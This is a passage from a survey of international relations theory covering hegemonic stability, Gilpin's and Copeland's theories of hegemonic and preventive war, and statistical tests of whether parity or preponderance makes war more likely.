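A defender can reasonably drop the second half of that sentence and say that a country with 40% of the rich world's output was still a hegemon. But that leaves the interwar years as the only modern period without one, and a single bad period has many possible causes. Timothy McKeown, whose doubts Joshua Goldstein reports in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, proposed that trade opens when the world is prosperous and closes when it is depressed. That would explain both the 1880s and the 1930s without reference to a hegemon.

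### Sharing the bill

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, criticized the theory's logic rather than its empirical record. The theory assumes that states other than the hegemon cannot act together. If a few large states can cooperate, a hegemon's decline need not end cooperation and may even leave states better off as a group.

For example, suppose that keeping the world economy stable costs 80 a year and is worth 200 a year to all states together, with each state benefiting in proportion to its share of world output. A hegemon with half of world output gains 100, pays 80 and comes out 20 ahead. Later its share falls to 35%, and a second power also reaches 35%. Stability is now worth 70 to each of them, so neither will pay the full 80 alone, and Kindleberger would expect stability to collapse. But if they split the cost, each pays 40 for a benefit of 70 and comes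 out 30 ahead, so the former hegemon does better than it did as sole leader. Hovi and Rasch (1986) found the same possibility in their own model in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*. They agreed with Snidal's conclusion but thought that his defence of it was unsound.

Splitting the bill still requires each power to resist cheating. Suppose that half the money buys half the stability. The net gains are then as follows, with the former hegemon's first in each cell:

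| | Second power pays 40 | Second power pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Former hegemon pays 40** | 30, 30 | −5, 35 |
| **Former hegemon pays nothing** | 35, −5 | 0, 0 |

In any single year, each power does better by contributing nothing, whatever the other does, and if both reason this way, they end up with nothing. But great powers deal with each other every year. A power that cheats gains an extra 5 once and, if the other then stops contributing for good, loses 30 in every later year. Cheating is worthwhile only for a government that values next year's gains at less than a seventh of this year's. Cooperation is harder to maintain in large groups. With ten equal states, a state that cheats saves its contribution of 8 and loses only 2 in benefits that year, and the others may not notice for some time.

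Snidal also pointed out that the argument covers only public goods, and free trade is not a pure public good. A government can open its market to some countries and keep it closed to others. In the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, for example, only the countries that signed the codes on non-tariff barriers were entitled to their benefits. When members can exclude countries that do not contribute, free riding is less of a problem, and the lack of a hegemon matters less.

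All this proves only that cooperation without a hegemon is possible. In the 1930s Britain, France and the United States could have stabilised the world economy together. In 1936 they promised each other steady exchange rates, but by then the open economy was gone. Robert Keohane's work suggests that they lacked international institutions. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) treated lasting cooperation as a puzzle for realists, who expect states to be in conflict. In *After Hegemony* (1984) he argued that institutions sustain cooperation by making agreements easier to reach and cheating easier to spot. A hegemon may be needed to set them up, but maintaining them is easier, so they can outlast the power that founded them. In the example, an institution would make sure that each power quickly learned when the other had stopped paying. *From Traditional to Institutionalized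 Hegemony* extends the idea to a "group hegemon", several great powers that contain economic crises together under an arrangement that shapes their behaviour.

Keohane's argument fits the 1970s and 1980s well, but so does the view that the United States never lost its leading position. It is impossible to tell from those decades which is right, because the institutions and the American lead both survived. The objection still seriously weakens the idea that there must be exactly one stabilizer.

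### Gilpin's cycle

Gilpin's theory of war is about when the order a leading state has created will last. Ikenberry's *Introduction* to *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics* (2014), a volume of essays on Gilpin, describes the resulting cycle of rising and falling orders. Gilpin called a system stable when no state expects to profit from trying to change it, even if some states have serious complaints about the rules.

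A state that grows stronger can change the international system more easily, so it expands its territory, influence or economic reach. The first steps are usually the most rewarding because they take in weak neighbours. Later steps involve more distant places and stronger opponents. The state stops when another step would bring no net benefit, and if it has become the leading power by then, the system settles under its rules.

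The hegemon then has to maintain what it has won, and Gilpin expected the cost of doing so to grow faster than its income. It must pay for garrisons and support its allies, who contribute less as the burden grows. Rivals copy the techniques that made it strong, while its own citizens come to consume more and invest less. Even a small difference in growth rates can eventually strain its income. If a hegemon spends 5% of its income on upkeep, and income grows by 2% a year but upkeep by 4%, upkeep's share of income doubles to 10% in about 36 years.

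Meanwhile the hegemon's prestige stops matching its power. By prestige Gilpin meant a state's reputation for power, which lets it get its way without fighting. A hegemon earns much of its prestige by winning a great war, and can keep it long after its power has declined. Borders, trade rules and diplomatic rank continue to reflect the old ranking of states, and the rising state sees that it could now get better terms. If states don't resolve this mismatch peacefully, a hegemonic war usually does. The victors write new rules that match the new distribution of power, and the cycle starts again.

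Prestige partly explains why two governments that can see an overtaking coming do not simply negotiate new terms, a question Organski left open. They may disagree about how far the overtaking has gone, because a declining hegemon judges itself by its reputation and a challenger judges itself by its recent growth. Each may sincerely think the other is asking too much, and the war that shows which was right does enormous damage.

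Gilpin thought a declining hegemon could respond in three ways. It can find more resources, by taxing more heavily or by reviving its economy through innovation. It can try to destroy the challenger in a preventive war while it still has the advantage. Or it can reduce its commitments, as Britain did before 1914 when it settled its quarrels with the United States and allied with Japan. Such retrenchment is risky because concessions may convince a challenger that it can demand more.

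Critics have questioned several of these steps. Nuno Monteiro, who reviewed the 2014 volume, reports that William Wohlforth found no evidence that leadership slows a hegemon's growth or that free riding gets worse as its costs rise. Wohlforth accepts that rivals copy a leader's techniques but thinks the leader can slow this down. The American share of output levelled off after 1970, which also counts against the idea that decline is inevitable. Jonathan Kirshner doubts that states stop expanding at the sensible point. He expects a rising power to become overconfident after a run of successes and a declining one to cling to commitments it can no longer sustain, which would make the world more dangerous than Gilpin supposed.

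### Thucydides and the hegemonic wars

Gilpin traced his theory to Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the Peloponnesian War (431–404 BC). Thucydides wrote that the growth of Athenian power, and Sparta's alarm at it, "made war inevitable". The political scientist Graham Allison later based his term "Thucydides Trap" on this sentence, using it to describe the danger of war between China and the United States.

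Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, attributed the growth of Athens to a change in what made a city powerful. Sparta had led Greece when wealth came from farming and armies fought on land. Then trade and navies became more important, and new city walls protected Athens from Spartan infantry. Sparta could not make the same change, because its economy depended on enslaved people, the helots, and its rulers feared that outside influences would set off a revolt. Athenian pressure on Megara alarmed them because control of that city would have given Athens a way into the Peloponnese, where it could have helped the helots. By then the Spartans believed that Athens would keep gaining power relative to them. Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked, but Gilpin thought this hardly mattered, because the Spartans acted on what they believed.

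Gilpin distinguished hegemonic wars from ordinary ones, in which governments react to each other's moves until they stumble into fighting. A hegemonic war involves nearly every state in the system, decides which of them will lead it and on what terms, and is fought by almost any means. He counted three in modern history: the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon (1792–1815), and the First World War, with the Second as its continuation.

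These cases are weaker evidence for the theory than they appear. Even by Gilpin's account, none of them produced a single unchallenged hegemon. After 1648, Europe relied on the balance of power for a century and a half, and its wars tended to be limited. After 1815, Britain dominated the seas and world trade, but an equilibrium kept order on the Continent. After 1945, there were two superpowers. Balance-of-power theorists could claim all of the first period and much of the second as evidence for their own theory. Gilpin also counted a war as hegemonic partly because it transformed the system, so his cases cannot independently show that hegemonic wars transform systems.

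George Modelski and William Thompson, who developed the theory of long cycles, drew up a different list of wars. In Modelski's scheme, a global war produces a new world power about once a century, and that power commands the oceans and long-distance trade. Portugal came first, after the wars of 1494–1517, followed by the Netherlands, Britain twice, and the United States after 1914–1945. Modelski omits the Thirty Years' War, and only the last two of his five wars match Gilpin's. Goldstein, who also doubts the economic side of the scheme, notes that Modelski never explained why the cycle should last a hundred years. Gilpin and Modelski's disagreement about most of the wars suggests that such lists depend heavily on judgement.

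Gilpin's theory differs from Organski's in three ways:

- **Who attacks.** Gilpin's theory does not single out the challenger or anyone else as the aggressor, and he thought it often impossible to establish who had started such a war.
- **Why power shifts.** Gilpin does not tie his theory to industrialisation. He applies it to ancient Greece as well, and adds that leadership itself wears a hegemon down.
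- **What makes a state want change.** For Gilpin a state seeks change whenever it expects the gains to exceed the costs, so he does not need dissatisfaction as a separate condition.

Organski's theory is easier to test as a result. Gilpin admitted that his own could not predict when a hegemonic war would come or who would gain from it. He compared it to the theory of evolution, which he thought was better at explaining the past than at making testable predictions. Even a third party may benefit, as Macedon did when it took over Greece after Athens and Sparta had exhausted each other.

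### Wohlforth's defence and Buzan's attack

Wohlforth has nonetheless argued that scholars would have learned more over the past decades if they had built on Gilpin instead of Waltz. He thinks Waltz's theory, in which the Cold War standoff looked stable, left them poorly prepared for its end. Gilpin taught readers to treat every order as temporary and to watch for a gap between a state's commitments and its resources. In Waltz's theory, states react to the mere possibility of attack, whereas Gilpin's states weigh how likely an attack is and may reasonably put wealth ahead of security when the danger is low.

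Wohlforth's strongest evidence is on the question of why no state has conquered the whole system. Waltz credited balancing, while Gilpin gave more weight to natural barriers, the difficulty of projecting force over long distances, and the economic and political limits on how large a state can usefully grow. Wohlforth reports that when researchers compared the two explanations across several thousand years of history, they found balancing to be a secondary cause at best. He took part in this research, so he is not a neutral judge of it. His case is weaker on the end of the Cold War. Gilpin had cast the Soviet Union as the rising challenger and the United States as the declining power, which was nearly the reverse of what happened. With the roles corrected, though, the same reasoning does make a peaceful Soviet retreat less surprising.

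Buzan (2014), in *Brilliant but now wrong*, admires the book's ambition but thinks its central assumption has failed. Gilpin assumed that international relations have not changed fundamentally in thousands of years, and Buzan objects that Gilpin defined the deepest kind of change in a way that excluded it from the analysis. According to Monteiro, Buzan argues that industrial capitalism transformed how societies generate wealth and power, so that world politics now evolves instead of repeating itself, and that hegemonic war has become extremely unlikely.

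Nuclear weapons make this difficulty worse. If a general war would destroy everyone who fought it, a rising state may become powerful enough to rewrite the rules but be unable to use war to do so. Ikenberry suggests that this favours the existing order. Gilpin ended the 1981 book cautiously hopeful about peaceful change, partly because war had become so destructive and territory less valuable. By 1988 he stressed that governments had seldom, if ever, knowingly begun a hegemonic war. They had begun smaller wars, often because they feared future weakness, and then lost control of them, which could still happen between nuclear powers.

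The peace since 1945 is still too short to show whether Gilpin or Buzan is right. On Gilpin's own list, the first three modern hegemonic wars were separated by peaces of 144 and 99 years. Buzan's stronger argument is that conditions have changed, because no government can now expect the gains from winning such a war to outweigh the losses. Gilpin's reply depends on leaders making mistakes, which his theory does little to explain because it assumes that states weigh expected gains against losses.

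## Copeland's theory of preventive war by declining powers

Gilpin listed preventive war as one of three options open to a declining hegemon. Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars usually begin this way. He expects the attacker to be the strongest military power and to believe that it is about to lose its lead. He calls this dynamic differentials theory because it considers both the gaps in power between states and whether those gaps are growing or shrinking.

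Copeland defines a major war as one that draws in all the great powers, is fought at the highest intensity, and could destroy one or more of them. According to Wei's (2002) Chinese review of the book, *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读*, he counts ten such wars since Athens fought Sparta, including the Cold War.

Copeland's theory offers a reason why two governments that expect one to overtake the other might fail to strike a bargain. The rising state can promise to respect the leader's interests, but it faces a commitment problem because it cannot bind itself to keep that promise once it is stronger. Copeland assumes that states are rational, want only security and cannot be sure what others will intend in the future. Under these assumptions, war can begin even if neither state is greedy or aggrieved.

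### Arms, wealth and potential

Copeland separates three kinds of power. Military power is what a state could fight with today. Economic power is its total output. Potential power consists of the resources that could become output later, such as population, raw materials, technology, education and undeveloped land.

A state that is strong militarily but weak in potential has the most to fear. Suppose a state of 60 million people has the best army on its continent, and a neighbour of 150 million has begun to industrialise. The smaller state's army may never again be so far ahead, and military spending cannot close the population gap. Copeland regards such a decline as deep and inevitable, as he does the decline of a state whose economy, technology and society are stagnating relative to those of its rivals.

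A rival may also pull ahead for a few years because it did well in an arms race or gained an ally. Copeland calls this a power oscillation. The state that has fallen behind can hope to reverse it, so he expects that state to adopt a hard-line policy, such as rearming or deliberately provoking a crisis, but not usually to start a war.

The number of great powers also affects when a declining state will attack. If there are several, it may face a coalition, and even a victory could leave it exhausted and vulnerable to a power that stayed out. It may also find allies against the rising state, which gives it less reason to fight. Copeland therefore expects it to attack only if it is clearly superior to every other power. With two great powers, no strong third state can join the victim or profit from the war, so the declining one may attack when the two are merely equal, and sometimes when it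 is the weaker. Copeland points out that Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs all fought when they were roughly equal.

### War now or war in ten years

For example, a leader might value the lasting security that victory would bring at 100 and defeat at 0. Fighting a war would subtract 30, whether the leader wins or loses. The chance of winning is 70% today and will be 30% in ten years.

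War now: 0.7 × 100 − 30 = 40

War in ten years: 0.3 × 100 − 30 = 0

The declining leader would do better fighting now than later, but the later war may never happen. Suppose living peacefully in second place is worth 80, and let *q* be the chance that the rising state forces a war in ten years. Waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × 80, so the leader prefers war now only if *q* is above 50%. If the decline were shallower, so that the leader still had a 60% chance of winning later, *q* would have to exceed 80%.

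The leader can also choose a hard-line policy. Assume that *q* is 70%, that a hard line carries a 15% risk of setting off the war at once, and that the leader values stopping the decline at 90. The policy has a 60% chance of stopping the decline if it is reversible, but only a 10% chance if it is all but inevitable. If the policy neither sets off the war nor stops the decline, the leader is left waiting.

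| Policy | Reversible decline | Inevitable decline |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 40 | 40 |
| Hard line | 66 | 33 |
| Waiting | 24 | 24 |

The leader takes a hard line if that can work and otherwise goes to war. A leader with little chance of winning now would do better to wait or make concessions, so Copeland does not expect weak states to start major wars.

The result depends heavily on *q*, the likelihood of a future war, which nobody can observe. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death" (quoted in Levy's *Preventive War*, 2011). Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), lists this likelihood as one of four expectations that set the strength of the preventive motive. The others are how fast the state is declining, how far behind it will end up, and whether it could win now with acceptable losses. Leaders judge the likelihood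 of war partly from existing quarrels, which a theory built only on power leaves out.

### The quarrel with Organski

Organski holds that the dominant power is satisfied and does not attack, and that the danger comes from the challenger. Copeland objects that a rising state does better to wait, whether it wants security, status or a larger share of the benefits. He argues that before both world wars, German leaders held back until they saw that Germany was declining. He also finds that the declining power brought on each of the seven major wars before 1900.

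Organski and Copeland disagree partly about which state to call dominant. Organski means the state that leads the international order, which was Britain before both world wars, while Copeland means the strongest military power, which was Germany. Germany could therefore be catching up with Britain in Organski's terms while losing ground to Russia in Copeland's. Copeland also cites evidence from Organski's side of the debate. Kugler and William Domke estimated that Germany's mobilised military power in 1939–40 was far from parity, at almost twice that of France and Britain combined.

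Organski's followers could answer that a challenger may doubt it has time to wait, perhaps because its growth is slowing or it expects the leader to strike first. But they would then concede much of Copeland's case, because the challenger would be fighting out of fear for its future position. The strongest objection to Copeland's historical evidence is that he mostly chose wars and dangerous crises. Such cases can show that a declining state started the war or crisis, but not how many declining states stayed at peace.

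### Hitler's war, Pearl Harbor and Cuba

Copeland applies the theory even to Hitler. He argues that Germany went to war mainly because Hitler and the generals feared the Soviet Union, whose industry grew quickly between the wars and whose population and territory Germany could not match. Wei, who admires the book, expects some readers to reject this. Hitler had called for conquering land in the east in *Mein Kampf*, several years before the first Soviet five-year plan, so fear of Soviet growth is a poor explanation of his aims, though it may help to explain why he was in a hurry.

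Japan was much weaker than the United States when it attacked in 1941, and Levy calls the attack an important exception to the rule that weak states rarely choose preventive war. Copeland attributes it to trade restrictions that threatened to cut Japan off from vital resources. His later books give commerce a central place, an approach he calls "dynamic realism", according to Responsible Statecraft. This emphasis on commerce makes the Japanese case easier to explain, but moves the theory away from its original focus on the dominant military power.

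The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 tests Copeland's claim about oscillations. He argues that in each of the main crises of the early Cold War, the state that foresaw decline began the dangerous phase. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and it was secretly building launchers for about 40 more in Cuba. The United States faced a sudden loss of advantage that it could still reverse by acting before the missiles were ready. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an immediate air strike. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then withdrew the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Copeland's theory predicts roughly this sequence, in which a risky hard-line policy is followed by a bargain.

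Historians disagree about whether the balance of power was what mattered. In meetings that Kennedy secretly recorded, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said on the first day that he thought the missiles did not change the strategic balance at all. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought they changed it substantially. Kennedy had also publicly warned against such a deployment in September, so his credibility was at stake whatever the missiles' effect on the balance. Khrushchev's motives are just as disputed. He may have wanted to narrow the missile gap, protect Cuba from invasion, or both.

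Serhii Plokhy's history of the Cuban missile crisis, *Nuclear Folly* (2021), raises a further doubt about Copeland's theory. According to the New York Journal of Books' review, Plokhy thinks Kennedy and Khrushchev "marched from one mistake to another". The theory allows for crises that get out of hand, but it assumes leaders weigh that risk before they act. It has more difficulty explaining leaders who misunderstood what they were risking.

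### The search for a general pattern

Douglas Lemke, who extended Organski's theory to regional hierarchies, looked for the preventive motive in a wider set of cases. In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003), he defined the motive in measurable terms, checked how often it was present when states fought, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. He found that it was common but had no consistent effect.

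This is good evidence against the idea that decline generally leads to war. It bears less directly on Copeland, whose claim concerns a few dominant military powers facing a deep decline. Levy also objects to measuring power shifts with a single combined index. For example, Japan in 1904 feared the completion of Russia's Trans-Siberian railway, and Israel in 1955 feared a Czech arms sale to Egypt. The standard capability indicators do not adequately capture either change. Still, Levy's own reading of the history partly agrees with Lemke's result, since he knows of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself.

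### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the monopoly from the first American test on July 16, 1945 to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. There were two great powers, the weaker was hostile, and American officials knew their advantage would not last. If dominant powers attack before they decline, this looks like the time when the United States would have done so.

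Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could threaten the United States. *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone 2003) recounts that within months of the end of the Second World War, an intelligence committee of the Joint Chiefs recommended a nuclear strike if Soviet progress pointed to an eventual ability to attack the United States. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy the atomic programme of any country that was not a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb would be far less damaging than one afterwards. In December 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini proposed redefining aggression so that the United States could strike first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) reports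 that the Joint Chiefs sent the board's report to the White House with those paragraphs bracketed for President Truman's attention.

But the United States could not have carried out a decisive attack. It had 13 atomic weapons in July 1947. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, the defence secretary and the Air Force chief urged Truman to consider a plan that required about 100 bombs, but the country had only 50, and 32 aircraft to carry them. A military study of May 1949 estimated that attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry without breaking the population's will to fight. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, notes that the next emergency war plan assumed such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

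Silverstone concludes that these limits were so severe that moral objections never faced a real test before 1949. They counted for more in 1950. NSC-68, the main statement of American strategy that year, forecast that the Soviet arsenal would grow from 10–20 bombs to 200 by 1954. It still rejected preventive war, partly because a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case for striking on the grounds that effective American superiority would never be greater. Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators", and the Air Force removed a general who had publicly offered to destroy the Soviet bomb sites. In a poll that July, 15% of Americans favoured declaring war on the Soviet Union and 79% opposed it.

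President Eisenhower was more willing to consider preventive war. He wrote in 1953 that an endless arms race might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 he had ruled it out because he could not prevent a devastating Soviet reply, saw no way to govern what remained after a victory, and did not think Congress could debate a surprise attack in secret.

A rival explanation for this restraint is regime type. Schweller (1992) argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Levy thinks this claim is too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which large majorities in Congress had authorised. Democracy may raise the threshold for preventive war without ruling it out.

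Copeland's theory can explain American restraint in another way. The United States led in output and technology as well as in arms, so losing the nuclear monopoly did not mean a deep and inevitable decline. Copeland would therefore expect a hard-line policy rather than war, and Truman adopted one when he set out to contain Soviet expansion. This defence is reasonable, and the shortage of bombs strengthens it. But "deep" and "inevitable" are judgements. Unless a researcher defines them before looking at the outcome, any declining state that kept the peace can be said to have declined too little.

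### Declining powers that cut back

In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), MacDonald and Parent selected cases by decline instead of by war, which avoids the problem with Copeland's choice of cases. They compared 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power suffered acute relative decline. Most of these states retrenched by cutting military spending and personnel, shifting burdens to allies and trying to stay out of armed disputes. Those that retrenched were markedly more successful than those that chose other policies, and the speed of decline largely explained how far they cut back.

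This counts strongly against treating preventive war as the normal response to decline, but less against Copeland's narrower claim, because MacDonald and Parent identified decline mainly from a country's rank by GDP. Many of their states were therefore not dominant military powers with a good chance of winning a major war. Retrenchment can also give other states a motive for preventive war. *Stuck Onshore* (2024), a study of American policy in early Cold War Europe, argues that a departing power cannot safely leave its allies to build up their own strength if a rival might attack them before they are ready.

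A declining state's fears also depend on how it expects a rising state to treat it. *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (The Federalist, 2019) describes Joshua Shifrinson's "predation theory", which holds that rising states prey less on a declining state that can still do them serious harm. If Shifrinson is right, a declining state with a strong army can expect better treatment than Copeland's reasoning suggests, and has less reason to risk war. But this protection lasts only as long as the army stays strong, and a state with a shrinking share of the world's wealth may doubt that it can keep paying for one.

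## Are equals or unequals more likely to fight?

Most of the statistical work on parity and war goes back to one small table, which Organski and Kugler published in *The War Ledger* in 1980. They compared power transition theory with two other models. In the balance-of-power model, as they described it, equality keeps the peace, and the stronger side attacks once power becomes unequal. In the collective security model, which influenced the peace settlement after the First World War, all other states unite against any aggressor, so peace requires a very lopsided distribution of power. Their version of the balance-of-power model combines claim (b), that equal power makes war less likely, with a prediction about who attacks. Evidence against it therefore does not affect claim (a), that other states resist a bid for dominance.

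### Organski and Kugler's twenty cases

Organski and Kugler measured power by gross national product, which is close to GDP. They concentrated on "contenders", the few states strong enough to compete for the leading position. They followed each pair of states over periods of about twenty years, because they thought power took roughly that long to shift enough to matter. Each pair in each period counted as one observation.

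| Power within the pair | No major war | Major war |
|---|---|---|
| One state preponderant | 4 | 0 |
| Parity, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Parity with overtaking | 5 | 5 |

All the wars were between pairs of states in which one was overtaking the other, but half of the overtakings were peaceful. The six pairs in the middle row were equal in power and did not fight, which fits balance-of-power theory and is evidence against the view that equality is dangerous in itself.

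The five observations of war are pairs of states, and they come from fewer than five wars, because a war between coalitions produces several warring pairs. Organski and Kugler recognised only four major wars after Napoleon's: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. If the five observations of war were spread at random among the twenty observations, all five would fall among the ten overtakings only 1.6% of the time. But the result could easily be luck if the five pairs represent only two or three independent events, since the chance would then be 24% for two events or about 11% for three.

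The four peaceful cases of preponderance are even weaker evidence. A quarter of all observations ended in war. If preponderant pairs faced the same risk, all four would stay at peace about 32% of the time. The table therefore gives almost no support to the claim that a dominant power keeps the peace.

The choice of wars and periods may also have favoured the theory. Organski and Kugler counted only exceptionally severe wars. When Kim (1992) applied their criteria to an earlier period in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*, he included the Seven Years' War, with 992,000 battle deaths, but not the War of the Austrian Succession, with 359,000. Governments do not know at the outset how many people will die, so a theory of why they start wars ought to cover both. Kim also notes that Organski and Kugler looked at roughly the twenty years before each war, so the wars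 helped determine which periods they studied.

### A wider set of great powers

In *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, Houweling and Siccama (1988) raised serious objections to this procedure and repeated the test with different data. Organski and Kugler had found a significant link between overtaking and war among the contenders, but not among the major powers as a whole. Houweling and Siccama found it in both groups.

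They divided the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight periods of roughly twenty years, so that the timing of wars would not bias the choice, although two of the periods still end in 1914 and 1939. They counted every war with a major power on each side. If neither state overtook the other, they called a pair equal when the two states' capability shares differed by 20% or less. Their article *Escalation to world war* (1992) gives these results:

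| Power within the pair | All major powers: pairs that fought | Three or four strongest: pairs that fought |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 17 of 75 (23%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Equal, no overtaking | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Overtaking | 12 of 26 (46%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

Among all major powers, pairs in which one power overtook the other fought about twice as often as other pairs. Equality without overtaking made no difference. These figures therefore don't support the view that parity preserves peace. They don't support the view that preponderance does either, since 17 of the 33 warring pairs were unequal.

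Houweling and Siccama's definition of overtaking weakens their main result. They counted a state as having overtaken an existing major power if it joined the major powers with a higher score. China in 1950 is one of their examples, so they list China, the United States and Britain as states that went through a transition and fought in the period of the Korean War. But China's economic output was still far below that of the United States.

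The 1980 and 1988 tests differed in method, measure of power and list of major powers, so it was unclear why the second had produced stronger results. To find out, de Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997), in *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities*, repeated Houweling and Siccama's analysis with CINC scores and with GDP, and varied the list of powers. They found substantial support for the theory, but the strength of that support depended heavily on the measure and on which states they included. This is a serious problem because the theory is about the moment when one state passes another.

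Overtaking may also be a proxy for another cause of war. Charles Doran proposed that the danger comes when the trend in a state's own share of power changes, for instance when the share peaks or begins to rise more slowly. Houweling and Siccama report that among the strongest powers, states that had reached such a turning point went to war in 11 of 20 cases, compared with none of 16 for those that had not. Turning points are much easier to identify decades later than at the time. Even so, Doran's result fits Copeland's theory, in which a state becomes dangerous when it sees its rise ending, at least as well as it fits Organski's.

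Kim changed the test in another way, by adding the expected support of allies to each state's power. He did this for the industrial era in a 1991 article on "alliance transitions", and in 1992 he extended it to the years from 1648 to 1815, using a new index built from army size, population and sea power. As the weaker side's strength rose from 15% of the stronger side's to equality, the estimated probability of war rose from 62% to 96%. Those probabilities ignore the other variables in the model, so the increase in the odds of war, about fourteenfold, is more informative.

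This is a large effect, but it comes from a narrow set of cases. Kim left out Austria, Prussia, Sweden and the Ottoman Empire, including several of the main land powers of the time, because he lacked naval data. Ten of his pairs come from 1800 to 1815. Kim acknowledged that the decisions to fight by the states in those pairs were not independent, and he treated his significance tests as only a rough guide.

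A balance theorist can also explain Kim's result by reversing cause and effect. If states form coalitions because they expect an attack, the two sides will become equal in power just before many wars, even if equality doesn't cause the wars. Kim's finding would then fit claim (a), because balance theorists predict that states will resist by building such coalitions. But the finding is still evidence against the hope that an equal coalition will usually deter the attack.

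### Before or after the overtaking?

These tests do not settle whether the challenger attacks before or after it overtakes the dominant state. Organski first expected the attack to come before, but the 1980 test found that it came after. William Thompson repeated the test in 1983, using naval strength to measure power, and found that the attack came before.

Both findings could be correct about the same war. According to Houweling and Siccama, the economies of the leading naval powers grew and declined before their fleets did. A challenger may therefore pass the leader in output while its navy is still well behind. If it attacks then, the war comes after the overtaking as measured by output but before it as measured by naval strength.

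Allies can also shift the date of an overtaking. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow note that declining states tend to look for allies, so a challenger that has passed its rival may still be weaker than the rival's coalition. Houweling and Siccama's data are too coarse to show whether an attack came a few years before or after an overtaking, because they had capability figures only for every five years and looked for war anywhere within a twenty-year period.

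### All pairs of states

Because there are so few great powers, other researchers have studied every pair of states. Stuart Bremer compared seven possible influences on the outbreak of war between 1816 and 1965. The most important was whether two states were neighbours, followed by the absence of an alliance, of an advanced economy and of a democracy. The absence of an overwhelming advantage in power ranked fifth. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* reports fairly similar results using newer data and methods that account for the similarity of a pair's record from one year to the next, though Bremer's finding about democracies proved less robust.

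Bremer's result supports Organski's view that very unequal states fight less, but it mainly distinguishes lopsided pairs, such as Brazil and Uruguay, from all others. Power transition theory depends on a much finer distinction, such as whether a challenger has 60% or 90% of the leader's power.

The ratio of two states' power doesn't show how powerful they are in total. *Gravitating toward War* borrows a model from the linguist George Zipf, in which contact between two places increases with their size and decreases with the distance between them. Large, powerful states have more ability and more reason to fight. When the analysis includes size, unequal pairs still seem less likely to fight than equal ones, but greater power raises the risk of fighting.

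A hypothetical example shows how the effects of size and inequality can combine. Suppose the risk of conflict is proportional to the product of two states' sizes, and that a size ratio of five to one or more halves it. Two states of size 10 have a risk score of 100. If one grows to 50, the product rises to 500, and halving it for inequality gives 250, two and a half times the original risk. So even if unequal pairs fight less than equal pairs of the same total size, a state does not necessarily make war less likely by growing further ahead of its neighbours.

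Lemke's work on regional hierarchies is the best attempt to test power transition theory itself on more cases. In *Regions of War and Peace* (2002), he grouped states by whether they could realistically use military force against each other, given distance and terrain. He found that parity and dissatisfaction made war more likely in these regional groups too, though Africa fitted the pattern less well.

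Gibler (2017) offers a different explanation for such results in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*. New states tend to appear in clusters, as the Spanish American republics did in the early nineteenth century. Neighbours that form at the same time under similar conditions often have similar capabilities, and their relative power changes little afterwards. They may also have unsettled borders and weak governments, which give them reasons to fight. In that case parity would accompany conflict without causing it.

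Gibler tested this with several indicators of the conditions under which states had entered the international system. Each one alone removed the statistical link between parity and the start of militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001. (A militarised dispute is one in which a state threatens, displays or uses force, usually well short of war.) He also found no relationship between parity and war in the same period.

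Gibler's argument is the most damaging challenge to the evidence from all pairs of states. A defender can reply that if parity between neighbours hardly changes after they form, its effect is hard to separate from that of their shared origins, which might lead to conflict partly because they produce parity. But this reply gives no reason to believe that parity has an effect, only that it could. The argument threatens the great-power tests less, because Germany, Russia and the United States did change rank, and power transition theorists care most about overtaking.

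The measure of power is another weak point. Most of this work uses the capability ratio, which compares two states' CINC scores. Carroll and Kenkel's *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019) found that the ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes end. Their own measure, built from the same data, did about ten times as well.

Their result concerns who wins a dispute, so it does not directly show that the ratio fails to predict whether one begins. A poor measure also tends to hide real relationships more than it creates false ones, so parity could matter more than earlier studies found. But Carroll and Kenkel then used their own measure to repeat a 2008 study of how power and benefits affect conflict, and found that conflict was most likely when the state with fewer benefits was preponderant. This is closer to Gilpin's idea of a mismatch between power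 and the existing rules than to the view that either equality or inequality is dangerous in itself.

Research has fairly well established that very unequal pairs of states fight less often than other pairs of similar size and distance apart. Researchers disagree about whether the inequality is the reason, and about whether parity is any more dangerous than moderate inequality.

### From pairs to the whole system

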